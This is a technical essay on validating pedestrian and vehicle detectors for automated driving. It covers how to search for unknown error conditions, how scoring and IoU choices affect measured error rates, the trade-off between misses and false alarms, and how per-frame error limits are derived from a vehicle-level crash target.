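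The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. A car that brakes for a visible pedestrian in daylight is in a known safe scenario. If engineers discover that the car misses pedestrians with umbrellas, that scenario changes from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe. Once they fix the detector, or bar the car from driving in the rain, the scenario becomes known and safe. There are also unknown safe scenarios, which the car would handle correctly though nobody has checked.

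*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers have to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and then show that the risk from the unknown ones is acceptable. The second task requires evidence about scenarios that nobody has thought of. One approach is to search for them automatically. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns conditions such as clutter and narrow passages into simulated layouts, and flags any layout in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. Such a search can find surprising combinations, but only of elements that its designers put into the simulator. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) starts from data instead. When the known conditions do not explain a statistical pattern, the method adds a new condition to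 the model, but someone still has to work out what that condition is.

### Sixteen million combinations

Suppose a team describes each encounter with a pedestrian by twelve conditions, such as light, rain, distance and clothing, and allows four values for each. That gives $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, combinations. At one minute per test, one simulator would need 32 years, though 1,000 simulators could finish in 12 days. With twenty conditions, the same 1,000 simulators would need about 2,000 years. Even then, the team would have tested each combination only once. A combination such as "night, rain, 40 metres, dark coat" fits countless images, and the network may get some of them right and others wrong.

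Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different conditions appears together in at least one test. Twelve conditions with four values each make 66 pairs of conditions. Each pair has 16 combinations of values, which gives 1,056 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

Pairwise coverage leaves out most of the larger combinations. The same twelve conditions give 14,080 combinations of three values, and 30 tests can cover at most 6,600 of them. The tests might include low sun with a wet road, low sun with a half-hidden pedestrian, and a wet road with a half-hidden pedestrian, but never all three together.

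In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) found a more basic gap in the test set for software that marks railway tracks in camera images. The test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but its weather labels included sun, rain and cloud and not fog. When they added artificial fog to the images, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Coverage compares a test set only with the listed conditions, so it could not have revealed that fog was missing from the list.

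### Spending a limited number of tests

Sahu and Carlan propose defect-based testing, which borrows from ordinary software testing the idea that a good test is likely to expose a fault. A testing team chooses a type of defect and a related measure of the test data, then adds images until the measure reaches its target. If the network's score then drops, the new images have exposed a weakness, and the team can repeat the process for another type of defect.

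A network that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of them in the original test set, 32.6% when the images contained artificial snow, and 98.3% in artificial images that produced patterns of network activity missing from the original set. The snow result is more useful because snow falls on real stop signs, while a car may never meet anything like the other images. Sahu and Carlan advise engineers to check whether artificially created defects could occur in the operational design domain.

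*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) describes a protocol that starts from dangers instead of measures of the data. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and a slice is a named subset of the images, such as night scenes. Hüger asked a language model for slices that matter in pedestrian detection, then cut the list to six by hand. He weighted each slice by how severe a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard detection is and how easily good average results could create false confidence. Pedestrians near vehicles, who may be partly hidden, got the highest weight (0.23), followed by night (0.19) and small or distant pedestrians (0.15).

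Simple software then tagged 1,000 images from a public driving dataset, using signals such as brightness and the size of detected people. An image's score was the sum of the weights of its slices, so one with small pedestrians, a crowd and people near vehicles scored 0.46. Hüger compared the 200 images with the highest scores (the RISC selection) with 200 chosen at random. An image counted as a critical failure if it belonged to at least one slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Critical failures made up 34.0% of the random selection and 98.5% of the RISC selection.

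The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and could never count as critical failures, so random selection could average at most about 37%. It came close to that limit because the detector, a small general-purpose model, missed more than 95% of the pedestrians in the random set. With a detector this weak, choosing images from the slices was almost certain to score near 100%. A detector that fails in only a few images would provide a much better test of the method.

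RISC also could not find error modes that did not appear in the images. Only two of the 1,000 images were night scenes and only three had glare, so the selection provided almost no evidence about either condition. The tags can also miss difficult images, because software that uses detected people to find them may give no tag to an image in which the detector missed everyone. Hüger acknowledges both limits and recommends that every result come with a statement of which slices have too few images, a recommendation that is probably more valuable than the increase from 34.0% to 98.5%.

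### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest they have only sampled. If they keep seeing species for the first time, many more probably remain. *STADS* (2018) applies their statistics to software testing, using an estimator that Alan Turing developed during the Second World War and I. J. Good later published. The chance that the next observation is of an unseen type is roughly

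$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once.

Suppose engineers investigate 500 missed pedestrians and trace them to 40 triggering conditions, of which 15 appear once and 5 appear twice. The chance that the next miss has a new triggering condition is about 15/500, or 3%. A rough minimum for the number of conditions still unseen is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, or about 22, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of conditions seen exactly once and exactly twice. The engineers have therefore identified the conditions behind about 97% of the misses they can expect, but perhaps less than two-thirds of all the conditions.

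Engineers can also estimate the value of further searching, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. In this example, investigating another 500 misses would cut the 3% to about 1.5%. The method also works when tests have exposed no errors. A first error would be something new, so the chance that the next test exposes one is at most the chance that it reveals anything new.

These estimates assume that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. Driving data often break both assumptions. If a camera records one half-hidden person in 40 frames, counting 40 observations makes $n$ too large and the estimate too low. Misses recorded in a city in summer are weak evidence of what the system will miss there in winter. Engineers also can only count the misses they notice, so they leave out any pedestrian that both the system and the labellers overlooked.

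The definition of a type matters just as much. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the estimator to machine learning to estimate how much of real use falls in situations with too little data. Its result depends on how engineers divide up those situations. If they file every miss after dark under "night", hardly any condition will appear only once and the estimate will be close to zero. The estimate will rise if they separate the same misses by clothing, distance and street lighting, because many conditions will then appear only once.

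### Does the list have to be complete?

A complete list may not be necessary. If engineers can show that the conditions they have not found are rare enough, they can assume that the car fails in all of them and include those failures in its risk budget. ISO 21448 leaves room for this argument because it requires an acceptable remaining risk rather than a complete list.

The logic is sound, but whether it helps depends on how the remaining risk is spread across conditions. Suppose dangerous conditions make up one encounter in 1,000. If there are ten such conditions, each occurring once in 10,000 encounters, a test fleet will almost certainly have met all of them after 100,000 encounters. If there are 1,000 conditions, each occurring once in a million encounters, the fleet will have met only about 95 after the same number of encounters, and would need 4.6 million to meet 99% of them.

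In the second case, about 90 conditions would have appeared once in 100,000 encounters, so the estimator would put conditions not yet seen at 0.09% of encounters, nearly as high as the original 0.1%. This bound would be valid but too high to support a claim of safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with so many rare triggering events, finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford.

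Retraining a network to fix known errors can introduce new ones, so the old count of failures no longer describes the repaired network. Engineers could instead count situations, which do not change with the network, but then they would not know which ones it gets wrong. Estimating an upper limit on what the search has missed is most promising for a system such as a shuttle on a fixed route, where the same situations recur. On open roads, engineers are more likely to find that the search is far from complete.

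### Signs of a weak search

A reviewer can learn a lot from how specific the team's listed causes are. "Worn lane marking beside a shiny tar seam, in low sun" describes a scene that a tester can reproduce, while "incorrect interpretation of camera data" does not. If most of the causes are vague, the team has probably filled in the table without investigating the network.

It also matters where the conditions came from and which ones the team removed. If the list matches the dataset's labels, the team may have recorded only what was easy to measure. In Hüger's study, the language model's output included a slice for pedestrians at crosswalks, but Hüger dropped it because the simple signals could not reliably identify those pedestrians. That was reasonable in a small demonstration, but it would be a serious omission in the safety case for a car that has to stop at crosswalks.

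The team should record when and how it found each condition. Without this record, nobody can tell whether new conditions are still turning up or estimate how many remain. A long period without discoveries is weak evidence that few remain if the test cars kept driving the same routes. The search is also suspect if the network's test scores never fell during it, because finding difficult cases should lower them.

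Finally, a reviewer can ask whether anyone else has searched for missing conditions. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review of the hazardous scenarios, or further analysis such as simulation. If two teams search separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many conditions both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 conditions, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has then found half of the first team's conditions. If its 30 are also half of all the conditions, there are about 60, and ten are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

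## Deciding which errors count and balancing misses against false alarms

A thorough search for error modes turns up more errors than a team can fix. Some may never matter, such as missing a pedestrian on the far pavement, but missing one in the lane can be fatal. Before sorting the errors, the team needs a rule for what counts as one, and it largely has to choose that rule itself. UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to support their claims about perception with at least a false-negative rate and a false-positive rate. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found that the voting version of UL 4600 did not prescribe how to run the tests behind those rates.

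### When a box counts as a detection

To match the detector's boxes to the labellers' boxes, most scoring programs use the same overlap measure as non-maximum suppression, shared area divided by total area. It is called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

Here $D$ is the detector's box and $G$ is the labelled one. If the IoU exceeds a cut-off, the program counts a detection. Otherwise it counts both a miss and a false alarm.

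The IoU cut-off for a correct detection varies between benchmarks. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.5 for Pascal VOC, a public image benchmark, and 0.7 for KITTI. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, and the detector draws 90 boxes with an IoU above 0.7, six between 0.5 and 0.7, and none for the other four people. The same output counts as four misses and no false alarms with a cut-off of 0.5, but as ten misses and six false alarms with a cut-off of 0.7.

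Small boxes are the most sensitive to this choice. At 50 metres, a pedestrian 34 pixels high is perhaps 14 pixels wide, and one pixel corresponds to 5 centimetres. The table shows what happens if the detector draws a box of the right size too far to one side.

| Sideways error | IoU | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels (10 cm) | 0.75 | Detection | Detection |
| 3 pixels (15 cm) | 0.65 | Detection | Miss and false alarm |
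| 5 pixels (25 cm) | 0.47 | Miss and false alarm | Miss and false alarm |
| 10 pixels (50 cm) | 0.17 | Miss and false alarm | Miss and false alarm |

Gauerhof and colleagues allowed position errors of up to 50 centimetres at this distance, so a detector could meet their requirement without matching any label.

The same rule can also be too lenient. If the detector draws the box 30 pixels high instead of 34, and narrows it in proportion, the IoU is 0.78 and the box passes both cut-offs. A car that estimated distance from the height of the box would place the pedestrian almost 7 metres too far away. Volk and colleagues argue that boxes need to be more accurate for close objects, because the car has less time to react. Their metric gives a poor box less credit when the object is close.

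### Errors that the labels hide

Labelling mistakes also change the error count. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the labellers overlooked 20 of them. The detector finds 931 of the 980 labelled pedestrians and 10 of the 20 unlabelled ones. The scoring program reports 49 misses out of 980, or 5.0%, but the detector missed 59 out of 1,000, or 5.9%. The program also counts the 10 unlabelled pedestrians the detector found as false alarms.

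That difference is tolerable, but for a very good detector, labelling mistakes can matter more than the detector's own. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 and the detector overlooks the same ones, a test can record no misses even though the true miss rate is 0.1%. More images with labels of the same quality would not reveal the problem.

Checking the reported false alarms by hand will recover the people whom the system detected but the labellers missed. Finding the people whom both missed requires an independent source. Hoss and colleagues describe tests in which a separate reference system observes the same scene as the system under test. Labellers can also step backwards through a recording from the moment a person is in plain view, and mark her in the earlier frames where they would otherwise have missed her.

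Benchmarks also leave some people out on purpose. Researchers usually score pedestrian detectors on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a collection of street images. The subset includes only people at least 50 pixels high and at least 65% visible. Missing anyone else does not affect a detector's score. If a detector finds 76 of 80 people in the subset and eight of 20 outside it, its published miss rate is 5%, but its miss rate for all 100 people is 16%.

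This is a poor way to judge safety, though it may be a fair way to compare detectors, since it leaves out the people who are hardest to see. The pedestrian who is 34 pixels high at 50 metres would fall outside the subset, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* includes a scene in which the scoring rule excludes someone standing directly in front of the car. A reviewer given a miss rate should ask how many people the test excluded and how many of those the detector missed.

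### High scores and a car on a collision course

Even with perfect labels, the usual scores treat all objects alike. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If ten cars surround a vehicle and its detector misses one without raising a false alarm, precision is 1, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95. The score is the same whether the missed car is driving away or about to hit the vehicle.

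In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated junction where the detector fails to report a car approaching from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other vehicles. Their object safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04, and they class any score up to 0.2 as a high risk of death.

The score (EPSM stands for environmental perception safety metric) weights each missed object by how soon a collision would occur and how much harm it would do. For a collision $T$ seconds away, the first part is

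$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{3(T-2.5)}},$$

which is about 0.01 at four seconds, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.99 at one second. The second part comes from statistical models of real crashes. The one for pedestrians puts the risk of death in a collision at 50 km/h at about 5% for a 40-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old. The worst error then counts 16 times and the second worst four times, so that many good detections cannot hide one dangerous miss.

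Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of sensors instead of a real detector, and set them up to produce dangerous misses. Their example therefore shows that a good F1 score can accompany a fatal error, but not how often this happens. Across 4,995 frames from 159 simulated crash scenarios, F1 averaged 0.97 and the object safety score averaged 0.70, and the authors acknowledge that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios. These averages may be unreliable, because the paper also reports a mean detection accuracy of 0.457, while its own formula gives about 0.95 when applied to its precision and recall figures.

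Any such metric also contains judgements that someone has to defend. This one gives a walking pedestrian full weight within a radius of 5 to 6 metres, which is far too small for a car that needs 25 metres to stop. Volk and colleagues were more cautious about cars waiting at a red light, and count a missed one as potentially dangerous because its driver might ignore the light.

### What 44 detectors missed

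*Revisiting the Evaluation* trained four designs of pedestrian detector 11 times each, starting from different random values, and tested all 44 detectors on CityPersons. It sorted the labelled pedestrians into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible and within braking distance | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible but farther away | 1,269 |
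| Environmental occlusion | Partly hidden by objects such as cars or plants, or cut off by the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Partly hidden by other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Partly hidden by both | 130 |

The braking distance for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road was 22 metres. At 60 km/h the same formula gives about 61 metres, which would reclassify many background pedestrians as foreground. A team therefore cannot say which misses matter until it knows how fast the car will be going.

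The authors also divided false alarms into three kinds. A scale error is a box centred on a person but of the wrong size, a localisation error is a box that overlaps a person too little to match, and a ghost detection is a box where there is no person. They argue that ghost detections disturb driving most, since the other two errors at least mark a place where someone is standing.

The standard score, for which lower is better, averages the miss rate over nine thresholds that allow between 0.01 and one false alarm per image. The authors calculated it for the "reasonable" subset, and then a similar score for foreground pedestrians, counting only ghosts as false alarms.

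| Design | Standard score | Foreground score |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The standard score depends mostly on distant pedestrians, who greatly outnumber the near ones. In the foreground, the design ranked second by that score came last, and the one it ranked last was close to the best. Some of these differences are within the variation between training runs, so the foreground ranking is not firm either.

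The authors then looked for the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. Seven of the 44 still missed one of the 348 people even at a threshold of 0.01. The other 37 could find everyone, but only with many false alarms. At its best threshold, every detector produced at least 0.48 ghosts per image, which would be nearly five a second at ten images a second. A tracker would remove some of them, but a test on single images cannot show how many.

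The right threshold also varied widely between training runs of the same design. A team that retrains its network therefore has to set the threshold again.

### A child hidden by a stopped car

The foreground category excludes a pedestrian who is half hidden behind a parked car 10 metres ahead, although few pedestrians are in more danger. If the car hides her completely, no category includes her.

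On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

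Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, a frame-by-frame test would probably record no miss, and recall could be 100% even though the car hit her. Labellers would have had nobody to label before she emerged, and the software detected her once she did.

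Waymo adds that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This compares reactions after the child appeared, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. If the car braked evenly, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at up to $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2}$, or about 15.9 mph. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone.

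The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation concerns whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The document does not suggest that the car failed to detect the child. Neither federal investigation had a reported outcome when Reuters mentioned them in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a report on two recalls Waymo announced on 20 November 2026.

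One of those recalls also involved a person hidden from view. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

A detector can only report what its sensors pick up. To count failures like the one in Santa Monica, a team would have to label the places from which someone could step out and check whether the car was going slowly enough to stop in time.

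### Moving the threshold

For objects that the sensors do pick up, the simplest way to reduce misses is to lower the detection threshold. If $s$ is the detector's score and $t$ is the threshold, the two error rates are

$$\text{miss rate} = P(s \le t \mid \text{pedestrian}), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = P(s > t \mid \text{no pedestrian}).$$

Raising $t$ can only increase misses and reduce false alarms. The only way to avoid the trade-off is to separate the two groups of scores more clearly, with a better network or better sensor data.

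Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for empty frames and on 5.4 for frames with a pedestrian. The car processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and nearly all of them are empty.

| Threshold | Misses per frame with a pedestrian | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.35% | 125 an hour |
| 3.7 | 4.5% | 4 an hour |
| 4.7 | 24% | 1 every 21 hours |

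Real scores do not follow such tidy curves, especially at the extremes, where the rare errors are, so a team has to measure both rates at the threshold it will use.

### Waiting for three hits in a row

Rounding the middle row gives a detection rate of 95% per frame and a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000, or 3.6 an hour. That is too many for a car that brakes hard at each false alarm. A common remedy is to act only after several consecutive detections.

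If false alarms in successive frames are independent, the chance of three in a row is $(1/10{,}000)^3$, or one in a trillion. At 36,000 frames an hour, the car would brake unnecessarily about once in 28 million hours.

The rule also delays real detections. The third hit comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres. The detector finds the pedestrian in all of the first three frames only $0.95^3$, or 86%, of the time. In the other 14% of encounters the count restarts, and in 1.4% the car still has not reacted after six frames. Requiring two hits in any three frames raises the chance of a reaction within three frames to 99.3%, but it produces a false alarm about every 1,400 hours.

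These figures assume that errors are independent from one frame to the next, but false alarms often persist. A shadow or reflection that causes a false detection in one frame looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Suppose that each false frame has a 90% chance of leading to another. The average can still be 3.6 false frames an hour, but they now come in runs that last ten frames on average and start 0.36 times an hour. Of these runs, 81% reach a third frame, so the car brakes for nothing about once every 3.4 hours instead of once every 28 million hours.

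Even if only 1% of the false frames belonged to such ghosts, the car would brake for one about every 340 hours. The false-alarm rate per frame is therefore almost useless for predicting unwanted braking, and a developer needs to record how long each false alarm lasts.

### Unwanted braking on American roads

Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-press article from November 2026, describes complaints about automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road. Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still active when the article appeared. Truck drivers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a bend triggered false activations. Another truck maker, Paccar,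 recently recalled trucks over their emergency brakes.

The eighteen complaints confirm that the fault can leave a heavy truck stationary in moving traffic. They are not enough to calculate a rate, because the number of hours driven is missing and many drivers never complain.

In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule on emergency braking for cars and other light vehicles. The rule requires them to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The president of the main carmakers' association said the rule would "frustrate drivers", and the association challenged it in court. The case has been on hold since February 2025.

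The rule also includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. In both, the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking. These are sensible checks of known triggers, but neither involves a bridge's shadow or a guardrail on a bend. A few passes on a test track also cannot show how often a car will brake unnecessarily over years of use.

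No carmaker has to pass these tests yet. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the 2029 date stands unless the agency completes the change. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Carmakers could make the braking systems react to weaker evidence, but with the same sensors and software this would also cause more false alarms.

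### How far to favour false alarms

The case for accepting more false alarms rests on the difference in harm. If $p$ is the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, $c_m$ the harm of hitting her and $c_f$ the harm of an unnecessary stop, braking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}.$$

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability that someone is in its path exceeds about 0.1%. The argument for such a low threshold is stronger for driverless cars than for driver assistance, because an attentive driver can make up for an assistance system that fails to brake.

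The formula needs a trustworthy probability, though, and a detector's confidence score often isn't one. It also applies to a single decision, while a car makes thousands an hour on mostly empty roads. Suppose that once every 10,000 hours, a car meets a pedestrian it can avoid hitting only by emergency braking. Lowering the threshold reduces how often it fails to brake in these encounters from 5% to 1%, which prevents one collision every 250,000 hours. If the lower threshold also causes an unnecessary hard stop every 100 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end crash, the change adds one crash every 100,000 hours.

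The change then causes two and a half rear-end crashes for each pedestrian collision it prevents. That may well be worth it at town speeds, because a rear-end crash usually does much less harm than hitting a pedestrian, but it may not be for a truck that stops on a motorway.

False alarms can also lead to misses later. Uber's one-second braking delay, a precaution against false alarms, used up nearly all the time left before the crash in Tempe. An engineer who accepts a high false-alarm rate in the detector has to make sure that nobody suppresses the alarms at a later stage.

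The car can avoid part of the conflict between misses and false alarms by braking gently after an uncertain detection and braking hard only once further frames confirm it. At 60 km/h, one second of light braking at 2 metres per second squared reduces the speed to about 53 km/h and shortens the subsequent hard stop from 25 metres to about 19. If the detection turns out to be false, the driver behind has had time to react. This works for a pedestrian visible from 50 metres away. When a child runs out from behind an SUV a few metres ahead, there is no time to wait for more frames, so the car has to be going slowly already.

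## Deriving error limits from a vehicle-level safety target

The limit on how many of the perception errors that matter are acceptable has to come from a safety target for the whole vehicle, because regulators and the public judge a car by its crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier template for safety cases, which claims that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template had no argument connecting the two claims, so nobody could tell whether 87% was enough to meet the crash limit.

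ISO 21448 calls for a limit on the vehicle's risk and refers to "performance targets" for parts such as the detector, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* points out that the standard never defines the term. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) linked detector errors to expected collisions in one idealised case, where a car has to brake for each of a series of stationary objects. Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso, developed a general method called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

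### Hazardous misperception patterns

ISCaP begins with driving situations in which a wrong action by the car would cause a crash. One example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The analysts then work out which sequences of perception errors would make the car turn too early. The car might miss the oncoming vehicle for several frames, or misjudge its position or speed. The situation and the error sequences together form a hazardous misperception pattern.

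*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes how to find the sequences by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour. If the dangerous behaviour is an interruption in braking, analysts first calculate how long it can last before harder braking can no longer compensate. They then work out which planner inputs would cause an interruption that long, and which detector errors would produce those inputs.

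If the exact set of dangerous sequences is too complicated to write down, analysts can use a simpler set that contains it, such as every approach in which the obstacle goes undetected for more than a certain total time. This treats some harmless sequences as dangerous, so it can only make the car look less safe than it is.

### Splitting up the crash probability

For each pattern $i$, Salay and colleagues multiply three probabilities. The exposure $E_i$ is how often the situation occurs. The misperception rate $M_i$ is the probability of a dangerous error sequence in that situation. The crash rate $C_i$ is the probability of a crash once both have occurred. Adding up the patterns gives

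$$P(\text{crash}) \le R + \sum_i E_i\,M_i\,C_i,$$

where $R$, the residual, covers crashes from misperceptions that fit none of the patterns. The patterns must not overlap, or the sum would count some crashes twice.

Developers can estimate exposure mostly from maps and traffic data, and the crash rate mostly from physics and simulation. When they retrain the detector, they mainly have to measure the misperception rate again. But the detector can also affect exposure, for example when a car avoids busy roads because its detector works badly there. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises a similar formula in an annex to ISO 21448, partly because some of its factors depend on the system and need their own validation.

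Developers can also use the formula as a risk budget. Suppose they allow one crash caused by misperception per million kilometres and assign a fifth of that to collisions with stopped cars, which gives one such collision per five million kilometres. If the car approaches a stopped car every 500 metres, it makes ten million approaches over that distance. If every dangerous sequence ends in a crash, such a sequence may occur in at most one in ten million approaches. The developers still have to convert this into a limit for single frames.

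### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues derive error limits from a vehicle-level safety target for a car that travels at up to 40 km/h and processes ten lidar frames a second. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data. They test it on frames from KITTI, which they describe as clear summer daytime driving in a small city.

At 40 km/h, the car starts to brake gently about 35 metres from the stopped car, so that it will stop 4 metres short. The most dangerous place for an interruption is 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the car has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. If the stopped car disappears from the world model at that point, the planner no longer brakes for it and the car may accelerate. After 0.48 seconds the car is travelling at about 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left. It needs 15.4 metres to stop even with its hardest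 braking, so a slightly longer interruption makes the crash unavoidable.

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 consecutive misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues count any approach with 14 or more misses as dangerous, even if the misses are not consecutive. This is cautious, because two separate runs of nine misses would do no harm. They also set the crash rate to 1.

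They measured the detector's miss rate for the car directly ahead, separately for normal and crowded scenes. A crowded scene has more than ten objects within 40 metres. They then raised each miss rate by a margin for sampling error, which is larger when there are fewer test frames. If the misses are independent and each frame has a probability $p$ of a miss, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at most

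$$M = \sum_{k=14}^{55} \binom{55}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{55-k}.$$

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on $M$ | $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.06 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution (bound × share) | $1.12 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.86 \times 10^{-5}$ |

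The two contributions add up to $9.98 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. The approaching car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.0022 of frames complete such an approach. Multiplying the three factors gives a crash probability of at most $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame.

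### One crash in 5,000 kilometres

Because a frame lasts only a tenth of a second, even the small final figure is equivalent to one crash in about 5,000 km, or roughly 320 crashes per million miles, from this hazard alone. That is more than three times a limit of 89 crashes per million miles. The figure is an upper bound, so the true rate could be much lower.

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound, although they are rare and the detector did slightly better in them. This is because the test included only 67 crowded frames, and the detector missed three of them. If it had missed the same 4.5% of 1,479 crowded frames, the sampling margin would have been much smaller, and the bound for crowded scenes would have dropped to about $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$. The overall bound would then be one crash in about 44,000 km with the same detector. Leaving out the sampling margins gives an estimate of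 one crash in about 850,000 km. These recalculations are not in the paper, but they use its formula. A developer who took the 89% as a sign that the detector was weak in crowds might retrain it, when testing more crowded frames would be the cheaper remedy.

The bound is this sensitive because a crash requires so many misses. Raising the miss rate from 4.5% to 9% multiplies $M$ by about 2,700. With a limit of one dangerous sequence in ten million approaches, a detector could miss a stopped car in about 4.5% of frames and still seem good enough for a target of one crash per million kilometres. This surprisingly generous miss rate depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses are independent.

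### When one miss leads to the next

Salay and colleagues themselves question this assumption. They consider it appropriate for typical cars, but if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. The cause of the error also matters. Rain may disturb each frame separately, but a car surface that reflects laser light poorly will affect every frame of the approach.

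As an example that is not in the paper, suppose the detector misses one kind of stopped car in every frame, and one stopped car in 1,000 is of that kind. A dangerous sequence would then occur in at least one approach in 1,000, which is ten times the combined bound, and the car would crash about every 500 km. The average miss rate per frame would rise only from 5.2% to 5.3%. Only one or two of the 1,479 normal test frames would show such a car, and those misses would look like all the others.

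The limit of one dangerous sequence in ten million approaches also means that at most one stopped car in ten million can be of a kind that the detector always misses. This requirement is far harder to meet than a 4.5% miss rate, and a per-frame score cannot show whether the detector meets it.

Weaker dependence also violates the bound. If the average miss rate stays at 5.2% but half of all misses are followed by another miss in the next frame, a run of at least 14 misses occurs in about 1.4 approaches in 10,000. That rate alone exceeds the combined bound, without counting approaches with scattered misses. If misses were independent at the same average rate, such a run would practically never happen.

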